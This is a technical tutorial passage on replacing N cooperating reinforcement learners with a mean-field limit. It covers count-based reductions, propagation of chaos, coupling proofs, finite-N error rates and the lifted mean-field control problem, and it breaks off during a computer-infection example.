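# Replacing N cooperating learners with a mean-field limit: the law of large numbers, propagation of chaos and the error at finite N

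## The cooperative problem with N agents and how fast it grows

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible over time. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning extends this to several decision-makers, or agents, that share a goal, such as the vehicles of a delivery fleet, the robots in a warehouse or the computers that share a network link. The number of situations such a group can be in grows exponentially with the number of agents, so methods that work for one agent can become useless for a few dozen.

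If the agents are alike and affect one another only through population averages, a mean-field approximation can avoid this growth. It replaces the N agents with one representative agent that interacts with the distribution of an infinite population. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to the study of large systems of identical particles in statistical physics. Because real populations are finite, the replacement usually introduces an error, and the theory is largely about the size of that error.

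### One agent

The standard model of a single decision-maker is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states X, a set of actions U, a reward for each state and action, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a transition rule P, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. For example, the decision-maker could be a computer that sends data over a network link. Its state is the length of its queue of unsent packets, its action is to send slowly or fast, and its reward rises with the amount of data delivered and falls with delays and lost packets.

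A policy is a rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. The value of a policy π from a starting state x is the expected sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(x) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ].

Discounting keeps this infinite sum finite. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy has a value above 1/(1 − γ). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call this quantity the effective horizon because it sets the time scale over which future rewards matter. For γ = 0.9, it is 10 steps.

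The Q-function is a finer version of the value. Q(x, u) is the expected discounted reward from taking action u in state x now and following the policy afterwards. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(x, u) = r(x, u) + γ E[ max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) ],

where x′ is the random next state. Anyone who has this function as a table can read off the best action in each state by looking for the largest entry.

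If P and r are known, value iteration finds the table by starting with any guess and repeatedly putting it into the right-hand side. Each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. With γ = 0.9 and a first guess of zero, about 70 sweeps bring every entry within 0.01 of its true value, however many entries there are. If P is unknown, Q-learning estimates the table from experience. After each observed step, it moves the entry for the pair (x, u) part of the way towards the observed reward plus γ times the best current entry at x′. The version that matters here, asynchronous Q-learning, follows a single stream of experience and updates only the entry the agent has just visited.

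### N agents and one planner

Now put N agents in the same environment. The joint state is the list of all their states, and the joint action the list of all their actions. In the general form that Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, set out, each agent's reward and next state may depend on both lists in full. A central planner sees the joint state and chooses everyone's policy so as to maximise the average

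(1/N) Σ_j E[ Σ_t γ^t r_j(joint state at t, joint action at t) ].

Because the agents have no separate interests, the N-agent problem is an ordinary Markov decision process for a single planner, not a game. Its states and actions are long lists, but the Bellman equation, value iteration and Q-learning all apply without change.

The joint Q-table grows exponentially with the number of agents, N. If each agent has |X| states and |U| actions, there are |X|^N joint states and |U|^N joint actions, so the table has (|X||U|)^N entries. For 100 senders with four possible queue lengths and two sending rates, that is 8^100, or about 2 × 10^90. Value iteration would still need only 70 sweeps, but the table is too large to complete even one.

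Learning is no easier. Proposition 2.1 of Gu and colleagues takes an existing convergence theorem for asynchronous Q-learning and inserts the size of the joint problem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every entry of the learned table lies within ε of the truth after a number of steps that is polynomial in

(|X||U|)^N · (N/ε) · ln(1/(δε)).

This number of steps is sufficient but may be more than necessary. The lower bound comes from the covering time, the time a learner takes to visit every state-action pair at least once. Each step visits one joint pair, so no exploration rule can cover the table in fewer than (|X||U|)^N steps.

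Sharper analyses of Q-learning have not removed the exponential dependence on N. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) improved on an older result of Even-Dar and Mansour with a bound that is only linear in the covering time, but that bound is still exponential in N. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) then lowered the dependence on the effective horizon from the fifth power in the best earlier bounds to the fourth.

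Nor is the cost peculiar to Q-learning. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound for every learning method, even one with a simulator that returns sample transitions for any state-action pair on request. Their hard case has many states that pay a reward of 1 per step and one dead state that pays nothing and has no exit. In each paying state, one action gives a slightly better chance of staying there, and the learner has to find out which. For small ε, a learner whose number of samples per pair is below a constant times

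log(number of pairs) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

will, in at least one such environment, miss the target accuracy ε with probability at least 1/4. For a joint problem the logarithm is N log(|X||U|), so the samples per pair grow in proportion to N while the number of pairs grows exponentially.

This bound, though, is for the worst case among all decision processes of a given size. A population of identical agents is a very special kind of process, and the proof does not rule out more efficient learning there. Any method that avoids the exponential growth has to exploit structure of that kind. Replacing tables with neural networks reduces storage, as Carmona and Laurière note, but exploring joint actions and learning to coordinate can still take a great deal of data as N grows.

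Other kinds of structure also help. If each agent interacts only with a few neighbours on a graph, local policies can come close to the best global one, but Gu and colleagues point out that on a dense graph the complexity can again become exponential in N. Factored value functions write the joint Q-function as a combination of terms that each involve one or a few agents. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses global information during learning and only local observations afterwards, but Carmona and Laurière caution that training still depends on joint actions and the global state.

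### What the mean-field approach assumes

The mean-field approach relies on sameness. All agents have the same states, actions, transition rule and reward function, so swapping the labels of two agents changes nothing. And each agent depends on the others only through two empirical distributions, the fractions of the population in each state and taking each action:

μ_N(x) = (number of agents in state x) / N,  ν_N(u) = (number of agents taking action u) / N.

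An agent in state x that takes action u receives reward r(x, μ_N, u, ν_N) and moves to its next state according to P(x, μ_N, u, ν_N). Both depend on the other agents only through μ_N and ν_N.

The network link in Gu and colleagues' test problem fits this description. N senders share the link, which has a capacity of c per sender. If the average sending rate F exceeds c, each sender's packet is lost with probability (F − c)/F. At c = 0.4 and F = 0.5, that probability is 0.2. To calculate it, a sender needs to know F, which the action fractions determine, but not which senders are congesting the link.

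Gu and colleagues add a smoothness condition for the approximation results. Rewards and transition probabilities must be Lipschitz in the two distributions, meaning they change by at most a fixed multiple L of the change in μ_N and ν_N. When one agent changes state, it moves a fraction 1/N of the population from one state to another, a total change of 2/N. It can therefore change another agent's transition probabilities by at most 2L/N through the state distribution. Carmona and Laurière call this property weak coupling. Two robots carrying one load together lack it, because each strongly affects the other however large the fleet is.

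### Counting agents instead of naming them

These assumptions permit two separate simplifications, which are easy to run together. One of them is exact and involves no limit.

If the agents are interchangeable, the planner needs to know only how many agents are in each state, not which ones. Bayraktar, Bäuerle and Kara (2023) prove this in *Finite Approximations for Mean Field Type Multi-Agent Control and Their Near Optimality* by relabelling the agents. If two joint configurations have the same number of agents in every state-action pair, one is a reordering of the other, and both give the same average reward. If the agents' random shocks are reordered in the same way, the next configurations are also reorderings of each other. The individual shocks are independent and identically distributed, so a reordered list of them is exactly as likely as the original. The next set of counts therefore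 has the same distribution in both cases.

The counts therefore form a Markov decision process. Its state is the number of agents in each individual state, and its action splits each of those groups among the available actions. Bayraktar and colleagues show that, for any N, including N = 2, the best value of this smaller process equals that of the original problem.

The size of the new table is a textbook counting problem. The number of ways to distribute N indistinguishable agents over M boxes is

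C(N + M − 1, M − 1) = (N + M − 1)! / ((M − 1)! N!).

The formula printed by Bayraktar and colleagues has M and N interchanged. For 100 agents and four states, the corrected formula gives 176,851 possible joint states when only the number of agents in each state matters, compared with 4^100, or about 1.6 × 10^60, when the agents are distinguished. The Q-function depends on the number of agents in each of the eight state-action pairs, so its table has C(107, 7) = 26,075,972,546 entries. At eight bytes each, they take up about 209 gigabytes, which a large server can hold.

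For fixed |X| and |U|, the count grows polynomially in N, like N to the power |X||U| − 1, which is 7 here. Going from 100 to 1,000 agents still makes the table nearly eight million times larger.

| Agents | Joint table, 8^N entries | Count table, C(N + 7, 7) entries | Infinite-population problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 19,448 | 7 dimensions |
| 100 | 2.0 × 10^90 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 7 dimensions |
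| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10^903 | 2.0 × 10^17 | 7 dimensions |

The exponent also depends on how many states and actions each agent has. With ten states and five actions, 100 agents have about 7 × 10^39 possible count vectors.

The literature does not always distinguish the exact reduction from the mean-field limit. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) credits mean-field techniques with reducing the search space from exponential in the number of agents n to order n^(|S||A|), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions of one agent. This reduction comes from symmetry alone and does not require the limit. The exponent can be one lower, because the counts must add up to n. The paper also notes that a polynomial-time computation may still be infeasible when n is large, as the last row of the table shows.

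Optimal policies for the count problem can also require agents in identical situations to behave differently. If the best plan has 30 of the 60 agents in some state send fast, somebody must decide which 30. Bayraktar and colleagues give this coordination burden as one reason for moving to the infinite population.

### Letting N go to infinity

With 100 agents, every fraction is a multiple of 1/100. As N grows, the possible fractions get closer together, and in the limit they can take any value from 0 to 1. The state of the population is then a probability distribution over four queue lengths, which takes three numbers to specify because the four fractions add up to one. The planner's action takes four more numbers, the fraction of senders at each queue length that send fast. This limit problem, called mean-field control, is continuous and has seven dimensions, or |X||U| − 1 in general, and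 N no longer appears in it.

Solving the mean-field problem with a table still requires rounding the share of agents in each state-action pair. With eight pairs and shares rounded to multiples of 1/100, the grid has C(107, 7) points, the same size as the count table for 100 agents. But we can now choose the grid spacing independently of the number of agents. Multiples of 1/10 give 19,448 points, whether the population has a hundred members or ten million. How coarse the grid can be depends on how smoothly rewards and transitions vary with the distribution, and this is one place where the Lipschitz condition is useful.

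The mean-field limit stops the problem from growing with the number of agents, but its size still depends on |X||U|. Gu and colleagues count on the order of (1/ε)^(|X||U| − 1) grid points for a mesh of width ε. With ten states and five actions, even rounding to tenths leaves about 6 × 10^10 points.

The limit problem is also inexact, because it ignores random fluctuations. With a hundred senders, the fraction at each queue length fluctuates around the proportion given by the transition probabilities.

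### Averages over agents that interact

The reason to expect small fluctuations is the law of large numbers: averages over many independent draws settle at their expected value. Let Y_1, …, Y_N be random quantities with the same mean and the same variance σ². The variance of their average is

(1/N²) · [ Σ_i Var(Y_i) + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(Y_i, Y_j) ].

If the draws are independent, all N(N − 1) covariances are zero and the variance of the average is σ²/N. The typical error of the average is the square root of this variance, σ/√N, so reducing the error tenfold requires 100 times as many agents. Suppose each of 100 independent agents is in a given state with probability 1/4. The fraction in that state will typically differ from 1/4 by about 0.043. With 10,000 agents, the typical difference falls to about 0.0043.

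Agents that share an environment do not stay independent, even if they start that way. If 100 senders begin with independent queues, an unusually large number of them may by chance have long queues and send fast. The average rate then exceeds the capacity of the link, and packet losses become more likely for every sender. After one step the queue lengths are correlated, so the covariances in the formula are no longer zero and the ordinary law of large numbers does not apply.

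How much this matters depends on the size of the correlation. If every pair of agents has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² · [ 1/N + (1 − 1/N) ρ ].

With N = 100, a correlation ρ of just 0.01 between agents nearly doubles the variance of their average. If ρ stays at 0.01 as N grows, the variance never falls below 0.01σ², and adding agents soon makes little difference. The correlation must shrink toward zero for the average to converge, and it must shrink at least as fast as 1/N for the error to keep its 1/√N rate.

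Weak coupling makes it plausible that the agents stay nearly independent, since one agent shifts another's transition probabilities by an amount of order 1/N. But all N agents have such effects, and each step starts with the deviations left by the previous one. A family of theorems called propagation of chaos proves that near-independence still persists.

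## Propagation of chaos: how interacting agents become nearly independent

In "propagation of chaos", "chaos" means independence. The usage comes from the physics of gases. In the nineteenth century Ludwig Boltzmann derived an equation for how collisions change the velocities of gas molecules. He assumed that two molecules about to collide have independent velocities, an assumption physicists call molecular chaos. But collisions create dependence, so the assumption could hold at the start and fail later.

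Mark Kac made this a precise question about probability. In a 1956 paper, he studied a simplified gas whose particles collide at random, and asked whether their initial independence propagates to later times as the number of particles grows. Gottlieb, in *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos*, dates Kac's definition to 1954. In 1966, Henry McKean extended the idea to particles that move continuously under random shocks while responding to the average influence of all the others. Alain-Sol Sznitman's 1991 lecture notes became the standard reference and popularised the short coupling proof described below.

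The definition concerns a small group of agents inside a large population. Let X_t^1, …, X_t^N be the states of N exchangeable agents at time t. The population is chaotic, with limit μ_t, if for every fixed number k of agents

P(X_t^1 = x_1, …, X_t^k = x_k) → μ_t(x_1) · μ_t(x_2) ⋯ μ_t(x_k) as N → ∞.

A system propagates chaos if chaos at time 0 implies chaos at every later time t. The number of agents considered, k, and the time t both stay fixed while N goes to infinity. The definition therefore covers any five agents at step 20, but it does not cover half the population or all times at once.

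Throughout this section the agents follow a policy chosen in advance, and all noise is idiosyncratic. (If a shock strikes everyone, the agents become independent only conditionally on that shock.)

### Independent agents and a predictable population

For exchangeable agents, chaos is equivalent to a law of large numbers. The joint law of any k agents tends to a product of copies of μ_t exactly when the empirical distribution converges in probability to the deterministic measure μ_t. In *Hierarchies, entropy, and quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field diffusions*, Lacker (2021) cites this as Proposition 2.2 of Sznitman's lectures, and Gottlieb credits it to Sznitman and Hiroshi Tanaka.

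To get from independence to a predictable population, take any bounded function f of one agent's state, and let f̄ be its mean under μ_t. Since all pairs of agents have the same joint law, the mean squared error of the population average is

(1/N) E[(f(X^1) − f̄)²] + (1 − 1/N) E[(f(X^1) − f̄)(f(X^2) − f̄)].

The first term vanishes as N grows, and so does the second if two agents become independent with law μ_t. Convergence for pairs (k = 2) is therefore enough.

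The other direction uses random sampling. By exchangeability, the first k agents have the same joint law as k agents picked at random without replacement. Picking with replacement gives a different result only if some agent is picked twice, which has probability at most k(k − 1)/(2N), or 1% for five agents out of 1,000. The k picks with replacement are independent draws from the empirical distribution, so if that distribution is close to μ_t, the k agents are close to independent draws from μ_t.

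Exchangeability alone does not make agents independent. If a single coin toss puts all N agents in state 0 or all of them in state 1, the agents are exchangeable but perfectly correlated. De Finetti's theorem shows that every infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated in the same way, by drawing a probability distribution at random and then drawing every member independently from it. For finite populations this is only approximately true. Lacker and Le Flem (2022), in *Sharp uniform-in-time propagation of chaos*, quote a bound by Diaconis and Freedman under which the law of k out of n exchangeable particles lies within order k²/n of a law generated this way.

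In an exchangeable population, then, dependence among a few agents that persists as the population grows can come only from randomness in the population's distribution. Chaos means that this randomness disappears in the limit. Whether it does depends on the dynamics, and Gottlieb gives an example where it does not. Every agent moves to state 1 if anyone is in state 1; otherwise everyone stays in state 0. Initially, all agents are in state 0, except that with probability 1/2 one randomly chosen agent is in state 1. Any five agents in a large population are almost certainly all in state 0, so the initial distribution is chaotic. One step later, the agents are either all in state 1 or all in state 0, each with probability 1/2.

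Weak coupling fails here because one agent in a million can move all the others. By Gottlieb's main theorem, propagation of chaos depends on a continuity condition. The theorem concerns sequences of non-random starting configurations, one for each N, whose empirical distributions converge. Chaos propagates if and only if the populations started from any such sequence are chaotic at every later time, with a limit that depends continuously on the limiting starting distribution.

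### A two-state example

A small example shows how dependence arises and how large it is. Each agent is in state 0 or state 1. If m is the current fraction in state 1, each agent is next in state 1 with probability

p(m) = 0.2 + 0.6m,

independently of the others given m. Half the agents start in state 1, so m = 0.5. Because p(0.5) = 0.5, an infinite population would stay at one half forever.

After one step the N agents are exactly independent, since each had probability 0.5 of landing in state 1. The fraction m_1 has variance 0.25/N. At the second step, though, all agents use the same random m_1. If m_1 happens to be 0.55, everyone's probability rises to 0.53. The covariance between two agents is the variance of this shared probability:

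Var(0.2 + 0.6 m_1) = 0.36 · 0.25/N = 0.09/N.

Each agent's own variance is 0.25, so the correlation is 0.36/N. Putting this into the earlier formula for the variance of an average gives

Var(m_2) = 0.25 · [1/N + (1 − 1/N) · 0.36/N] = 0.34/N − 0.09/N²,

compared with 0.25/N for independent agents.

Later steps follow the same rule. Each one multiplies the existing variance by about 0.36 and adds about 0.25/N of new sampling noise.

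| Step | Correlation of two agents | Variance of m | Typical deviation from 0.5, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25/N | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.36/N | 0.34/N | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.49/N | 0.37/N | 0.061 |
| Long run | 0.56/N | 0.39/N | 0.062 |

The correlation shrinks at the 1/N rate that the law of large numbers requires, and m converges to one half. But interaction raises the variance of m at step 2 by about 36%, whether N is a hundred or a million, because the tiny covariances add up over N(N − 1) ordered pairs. A formula for independent agents would therefore give the right rate for the fluctuations of m but the wrong constant, however large N is.

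### The coupling proof

Few systems permit such an exact calculation. The general proof compares the real agents with imaginary ones that are independent by construction.

Write each agent's next state as a function F of its current state, the population's distribution and a private random shock. The N real agents follow

X_{t+1}^i = F(X_t^i, μ_t^N, ε_{t+1}^i),

where μ_t^N is their empirical distribution. Alongside them, run N copies of the limit agent:

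Y_{t+1}^i = F(Y_t^i, μ_t, ε_{t+1}^i), where μ_t is the law of Y_t^i.

Agent i and copy i start in the same state, receive the same shocks, and differ only in the distribution they respond to. Since μ_t is not random, no copy affects another, and the copies remain independent.

The proof assumes that F is Lipschitz on average. For constants c and C,

E|F(x, μ, ε) − F(y, ν, ε)| ≤ c |x − y| + C W(μ, ν),

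where W is the Wasserstein distance. If the states are categories, |x − y| is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Let a_t be the expected distance between an agent and its copy at time t, which by exchangeability is the same for all i. The assumption gives

a_{t+1} ≤ c a_t + C E[W(μ_t^N, μ_t)].

The distance in the last term compares the real population with the limit. Insert the copies' empirical distribution between them and apply the triangle inequality:

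- The real population is within a_t of the copies' empirical distribution, in expectation, because moving each agent onto its own copy is one way to turn the first distribution into the second.
- The copies' empirical distribution differs from μ_t by the sampling error of N independent draws. Call the largest expected value of this error over the times considered s_N. The ordinary law of large numbers applies to it.

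Together these give a recursion in which the new distance is at most a multiple of the old one plus a sampling error:

a_{t+1} ≤ (c + C) a_t + C s_N.

Since a_0 = 0, iterating with L = c + C yields

a_t ≤ C s_N (1 + L + L² + … + L^{t−1}).

At any fixed t the sum does not depend on N, so a_t goes to zero as fast as s_N does. Both forms of chaos follow. The total expected distance between any k agents and their k independent copies is at most k a_t, and the expected Wasserstein distance between the whole population and μ_t is at most a_t + s_N.

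In the two-state example, let the shock be a uniform random number U between 0 and 1. A real agent moves to state 1 if U is below 0.2 + 0.6m, and its copy does so if U is below 0.5. Their states differ only if U falls between the two thresholds, which has probability 0.6|m − 0.5|. With 100 agents, an agent and its copy are certain to be in the same state after one step, and they differ with probability 0.024 after two.

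Vuckovic (2026), in *Propagation of Chaos for Nonlinear Markov Chains*, gives a variant that bounds the population's error before turning to individual agents. Let Φ be the map that sends the current distribution to the next one in the limit model, and let τ be its Lipschitz constant. The expected error e_t = E[W(μ_t^N, μ_t)] satisfies

e_t ≤ s_N + τ e_{t−1},

where s_N now bounds the sampling error made in a single step. This works because the agents' next states are independent once the current configuration is given. Vuckovic also treats them as identically distributed, which is true only if transition probabilities do not depend on an agent's own state. The gap is easy to repair: unequal probabilities can only reduce the variance of the fraction of agents in any set of states.

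The variant can give better constants because τ is at most c + C and may be smaller. In the example, τ = 0.6 and s_N is at most 0.5/√N, so the error never exceeds 1.25/√N. For 100 agents this bound is 0.125, about twice the true long-run deviation of 0.062. The bound is loose because the recursion adds errors as if they were always in the same direction, while errors from separate steps partly cancel.

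### Convergence without a rate

If F is merely continuous, the agents still converge to their copies, but without a guaranteed speed. Proposition 2.3 of Carmona and Laurière, quoted from work by Motte and Pham, covers this case for agents that take actions. Without common noise, the N-agent dynamics are

X_{t+1}^{i,N} = F(X_t^{i,N}, α_t^i, M_t^N, ε_{t+1}^i),

where α_t^i is agent i's action and M_t^N is the joint empirical distribution of states and actions.

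The proposition concerns an open-loop policy, a sequence of functions, fixed beforehand, that determine an agent's action from its initial randomness, its past shocks and its own randomisation. An agent therefore takes the same actions in a finite population of any size N as in an infinite one, although its states depend on N.

With the action held fixed, F must be continuous in the state and the distribution at any given state and distribution, for almost every value of the private shock. Requiring this for "almost every" value rather than all values allows finite state spaces, where an agent has to jump from one state to another. In the two-state example, F is discontinuous at a given m only if U equals 0.2 + 0.6m exactly, which has probability zero.

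Under this condition, for every agent i and every fixed time t, with probability 1:

- the state X_t^{i,N} converges to the state X_t^i of the limit agent that receives the same shocks;
- the empirical distribution M_t^N converges weakly to the joint law of the limit agent's state and action, meaning that the population average of every bounded continuous function converges.

Almost-sure convergence is stronger than convergence in probability. If the state space is finite, then for almost every realisation of the shocks there is a population size beyond which agent 7 at step 20 is in the same state as its limit copy. That size depends on the realisation, and the theorem gives no estimate of it.

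If the one-step reward is also bounded, and continuous in the state and the distribution, the policy's N-agent value converges to its value in the mean-field limit. Convergence at each fixed time is enough because discounting leaves only finitely many steps that matter for any given accuracy.

Carmona and Laurière acknowledge that Motte and Pham's proof covers only compact state and action spaces. This does not affect the tabular problems introduced earlier, because finite spaces are compact. A greater limitation is that the policy cannot depend on the actual population. A shared policy that depends on the empirical distribution will choose slightly different actions at finite N than in the limit. The coupling argument extends to such a policy if its action probabilities vary smoothly with the distribution, because the policy can then be absorbed into F. The proposition also does not cover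 a separate policy optimised for each N.

### How large the error is

The speed of convergence depends on the error measure. For the population average of one bounded function, such as the average sending rate on a network link, the typical error is of order 1/√N. Lacker derives this for interacting diffusions, particles that move continuously under random shocks. He shows that the joint law of two particles is within order 1/N of a product law, and uses the fact that the mean squared error of an average depends only on the joint law of pairs. An older bound of order 1/√N for pairs would have given a weaker bound on the typical error, of order N^(−1/4).

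The Wasserstein distance is more demanding. It controls the averages of all functions with Lipschitz constant 1 at once, including whichever function the sample happens to represent worst. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound its expected value for N independent draws from a distribution on d-dimensional space. If the distribution does not have very heavy tails, the bound is a constant times

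- N^(−1/2) for d = 1;
- N^(−1/2) log(1 + N) for d = 2;
- N^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3.

Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many agents in one dimension and a million times as many in six.

Fournier and Guillin use the uniform distribution on a cube to show that the slow rate actually occurs. If the cube is divided into about N small cubes with sides proportional to N^(−1/d), a fixed share of them will typically contain none of the N random points. The probability mass in each empty cube then has to travel a distance of order N^(−1/d) to reach a sample point. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) confirms more generally that a d-dimensional distribution gives a rate of exactly N^(−1/d).

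Finite state spaces avoid this problem. Fournier and Guillin note that for a distribution on two points, the error is of order N^(−1/2) in any dimension. With |X| categories at distance 1 from each other, the expected error is at most ½√((|X| − 1)/N). For 100 independent senders with four possible queue lengths, this bound is about 0.087, so on average at most 8.7% of the senders would have to change state to match the limit exactly.

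The slow rate in high dimensions also applies to interacting agents, even when their dynamics are very stable. Vuckovic constructs a system on a cube in which, at each step, an agent stays where it is, jumps to the position of a randomly chosen agent or jumps to a uniformly random point, each with probability 1/3. The Wasserstein error of the empirical distribution is at least a constant multiple of N^(−1/d) at every step. If the agents start with uniform positions, the mean-field limit nevertheless gives the distribution of each agent's position exactly, at every step and for every N.

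Because of this gap between one agent and the population, a rate for the empirical distribution can be a poor guide to the law of a few agents. Lacker treats the law of k agents directly and measures its difference from a product by the relative entropy, the expected logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Earlier work bounded the relative entropy for all n agents and divided it among groups, which gave a bound of order k/n for a group of k. Lacker instead bounds the relative entropy for k agents in terms of that for k + 1, and the resulting chain of inequalities gives a bound of order (k/n)². The law of k agents is therefore within order k/n of a product in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, whereas the older bound gave order √(k/n).

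An exactly solvable Gaussian system shows that the entropy rate cannot be improved in general. The two-state example has the same dependence on N, though it lies outside Lacker's setting of continuous diffusions. At step 2, two agents are in the same state with probability 0.5 + 0.18/N, and the total variation distance of their joint distribution from independence is 0.18/N. With 100 agents, that distance is 0.0018. The coupling argument guarantees only that the probability of at least one of the two agents differing from its independent copy is at most 0.048.

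The constants in Lacker's theorem are much less sharp, as he says. Suppose the force one particle can exert has size at most 1, the noise has unit strength, the time horizon is 1 and the particles start independent. His formulas then give a total variation bound of about 2,800k/n, which is informative only if the total number of particles n is more than 2,800 times the group size k.

The bounds also show that near-independence extends to groups whose size k grows with n, provided that k/n goes to zero. It does not extend to the full system, whose entropy typically stays of constant order, as Lacker and Le Flem note. The 36% excess variance in the two-state example comes from this remaining dependence.

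### Errors over time

All the results so far hold at a fixed time, and their constants can grow quickly with that time. The coupling bound contains the sum 1 + L + … + L^{t−1}, which grows geometrically if L exceeds 1. Lacker's constant grows exponentially with the time horizon. In the case just described, extending the horizon from 1 to 2 multiplies his entropy bound by about 325,000.

Sometimes the error itself grows, not just the bound. Change the two-state example so that each agent copies the state of a randomly chosen agent, which makes p(m) = m. An infinite population that starts at one half still stays there. In a finite population, nothing pulls m back after a random deviation, and the sampling errors accumulate:

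Var(m_t) = 0.25 · [1 − (1 − 1/N)^t].

For fixed t, this variance goes to zero as N grows, so propagation of chaos holds at every fixed time. For fixed N, it tends to 0.25 as t grows, which is the variance when all agents are in state 0 or all are in state 1, with equal probability. Every finite population therefore eventually moves away from the mean-field limit, but larger ones take longer. A population of 100 agents reaches half that variance in 69 steps, and one of 10,000 agents in about 6,900.

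Errors grow faster if the dynamics amplify them. If each agent looks at three randomly chosen agents and adopts the majority state, then p(m) = 3m² − 2m³. One half is again a fixed point, but the slope there is 1.5, so small deviations grow by half at every step. With 10,000 agents, the typical deviation is 0.005 after one step and about 0.034 after five. A linear approximation gives 0.26 after ten steps, by which time the population has usually moved far toward agreement on one state.

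A bound that holds uniformly in time therefore requires old errors to shrink, and the simplest way to ensure this is contraction. If the map Φ multiplies distances between distributions by at most τ < 1, the recursion e_t ≤ s_N + τ e_{t−1} keeps the error below s_N/(1 − τ) at all times. In the original two-state example τ is 0.6, so the variance levels off at 0.39/N.

Vuckovic also treats systems that do not contract at every step but eventually forget where they started. Suppose that the error is at most of order τ^t N^(−1/d), with τ now above 1, and that both the limit model and the N-agent system approach their long-run distributions at a geometric rate α^t, with α below 1. The growing bound is useful early on, and the forgetting takes over later. Using whichever is smaller gives an error of order N^(−κ) at all times, with

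κ = (1/d) · log(1/α) / log(τ/α).

If τ = 2 and α = 1/2, the exponent is half of the usual 1/d, so making the bound uniform in time gives a slower rate. Vuckovic calls the forgetting assumption strong because the N-agent system has to satisfy it with constants that do not depend on N.

*Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for the Cucker-Smale model* (Gerber and Vaes, 2025) also combines a finite-time estimate with long-run stability. In the Cucker–Smale model of flocking, each individual adjusts its velocity towards the velocities of the others. The result holds when the interaction is strong enough, because strong alignment damps differences. Lacker and Le Flem instead obtain the (k/n)² entropy rate at all times when the noise is large enough relative to the interaction. They also assume that the limiting distributions satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition that makes relative entropy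 decay. So a strong interaction can help or hurt, depending on whether it corrects or reinforces deviations.

Lacker and Le Flem's counterexample is the Kuramoto model, in which noisy oscillators move around a circle and influence each other's positions. Above a critical interaction strength, the infinite population can form a cluster that stays in place forever. Any rotation of the cluster is equally stable, so the limit has infinitely many stationary distributions. A finite population has only one, because noise slowly carries the cluster around the circle, so the population cannot remain close to every stationary distribution of the limit. Lacker and Le Flem also cite a result that a population that does not start out uniform stays close to the limit at all times up to a rotation, which means the limit describes the cluster's shape correctly but not its position.

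With a discounted objective, the error bound need not be uniform in time. The objective weights an error at step t by γ^t, so a bound that grows like L^t still has a finite discounted sum if γL is below 1.

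## The representative-agent problem and the sense in which it is exact

Propagation of chaos describes how a large population behaves under a policy chosen in advance. Mean-field control (MFC) is the problem of choosing that policy for an infinite population. The planner seeks the shared policy that maximizes a representative agent's expected discounted reward. Because every other agent follows the same policy, the planner must account for how changing it also changes the distribution that the representative agent faces.

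### The representative agent and the population

In the formulation of Gu and colleagues, the representative agent has a random state x_t with distribution μ_t. It draws an action u_t from the probabilities π_t(x_t, μ_t), receives the reward r(x_t, μ_t, u_t, ν_t) and moves to a new state according to P(· | x_t, μ_t, u_t, ν_t). The functions r and P are those of the N-agent problem. The distributions μ_t and

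ν_t(u) = Σ_x μ_t(x) π_t(x, μ_t)(u)

take the place of the empirical distributions of states and actions. The best value from a starting distribution μ is

v(μ) = sup over π of E[ Σ_t γ^t r(x_t, μ_t, u_t, ν_t) ], with x_0 drawn from μ,

where "sup" is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum if some policy attains it.

Here μ_t denotes both the probability that one agent is in each state and the fraction of the population in each state. In a finite population these differ, because only the fractions are random. Propagation of chaos justifies using one symbol for both in the limit.

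Once the planner has seen μ_t, all that remains is to set the action probabilities for each individual state. Call this decision rule h_t, so that h_t(x)(u) is the probability of action u in state x. The representative agent is then in state x and takes action u with probability μ_t(x) h_t(x)(u). Summing over all such pairs gives the next distribution, μ_{t+1} = Φ(μ_t, h_t), and the expected reward, r(μ_t, h_t):

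Φ(μ, h)(y) = Σ_x Σ_u P(y | x, μ, u, ν) μ(x) h(x)(u),

r(μ, h) = Σ_x Σ_u r(x, μ, u, ν) μ(x) h(x)(u).

Here ν is the action distribution that μ and h produce together. The function r with four arguments is the reward of one agent, and r with two arguments is the average reward of the population.

Given μ and h, both sums are deterministic. Each agent's next state is still uncertain, but the private shocks average out over the population, so the next distribution is certain. The value of a policy becomes the sum Σ_t γ^t r(μ_t, h_t), without an expectation. This is the lifted problem, a deterministic decision process whose state is the distribution μ and whose action is the rule h. With common noise, the next distribution would be random, because a shock that hits every agent does not average out.

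### One step for a population of computers

Carmona and Laurière use a cybersecurity model as their running example. Each computer is either defended (D) or undefended (U), and either infected (I) or susceptible (S), so it has four possible states, DI, DS, UI and US. It can either request a change of protection status or keep its current one. The planner's rule therefore consists of four switching probabilities, one for each state, and each computer makes its own random draw.

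This example of one step uses illustrative numbers and holds the intensity of attacks constant, although it is a common shock in the full model. Let I be the infected fraction of the population. An undefended susceptible computer becomes infected with probability 0.1 + 0.5I, and a defended one with a third of that probability. Every infected computer recovers with probability 0.5. A requested change of protection takes effect at the end of the step.

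Suppose 10% of the computers are in state DI and 30% are in each of the other three states, so I = 0.4. The infection probability is then 0.3 without protection and 0.1 with it. The planner switches every computer in UI, switches each computer in US with probability 0.5, and switches no defended computers.

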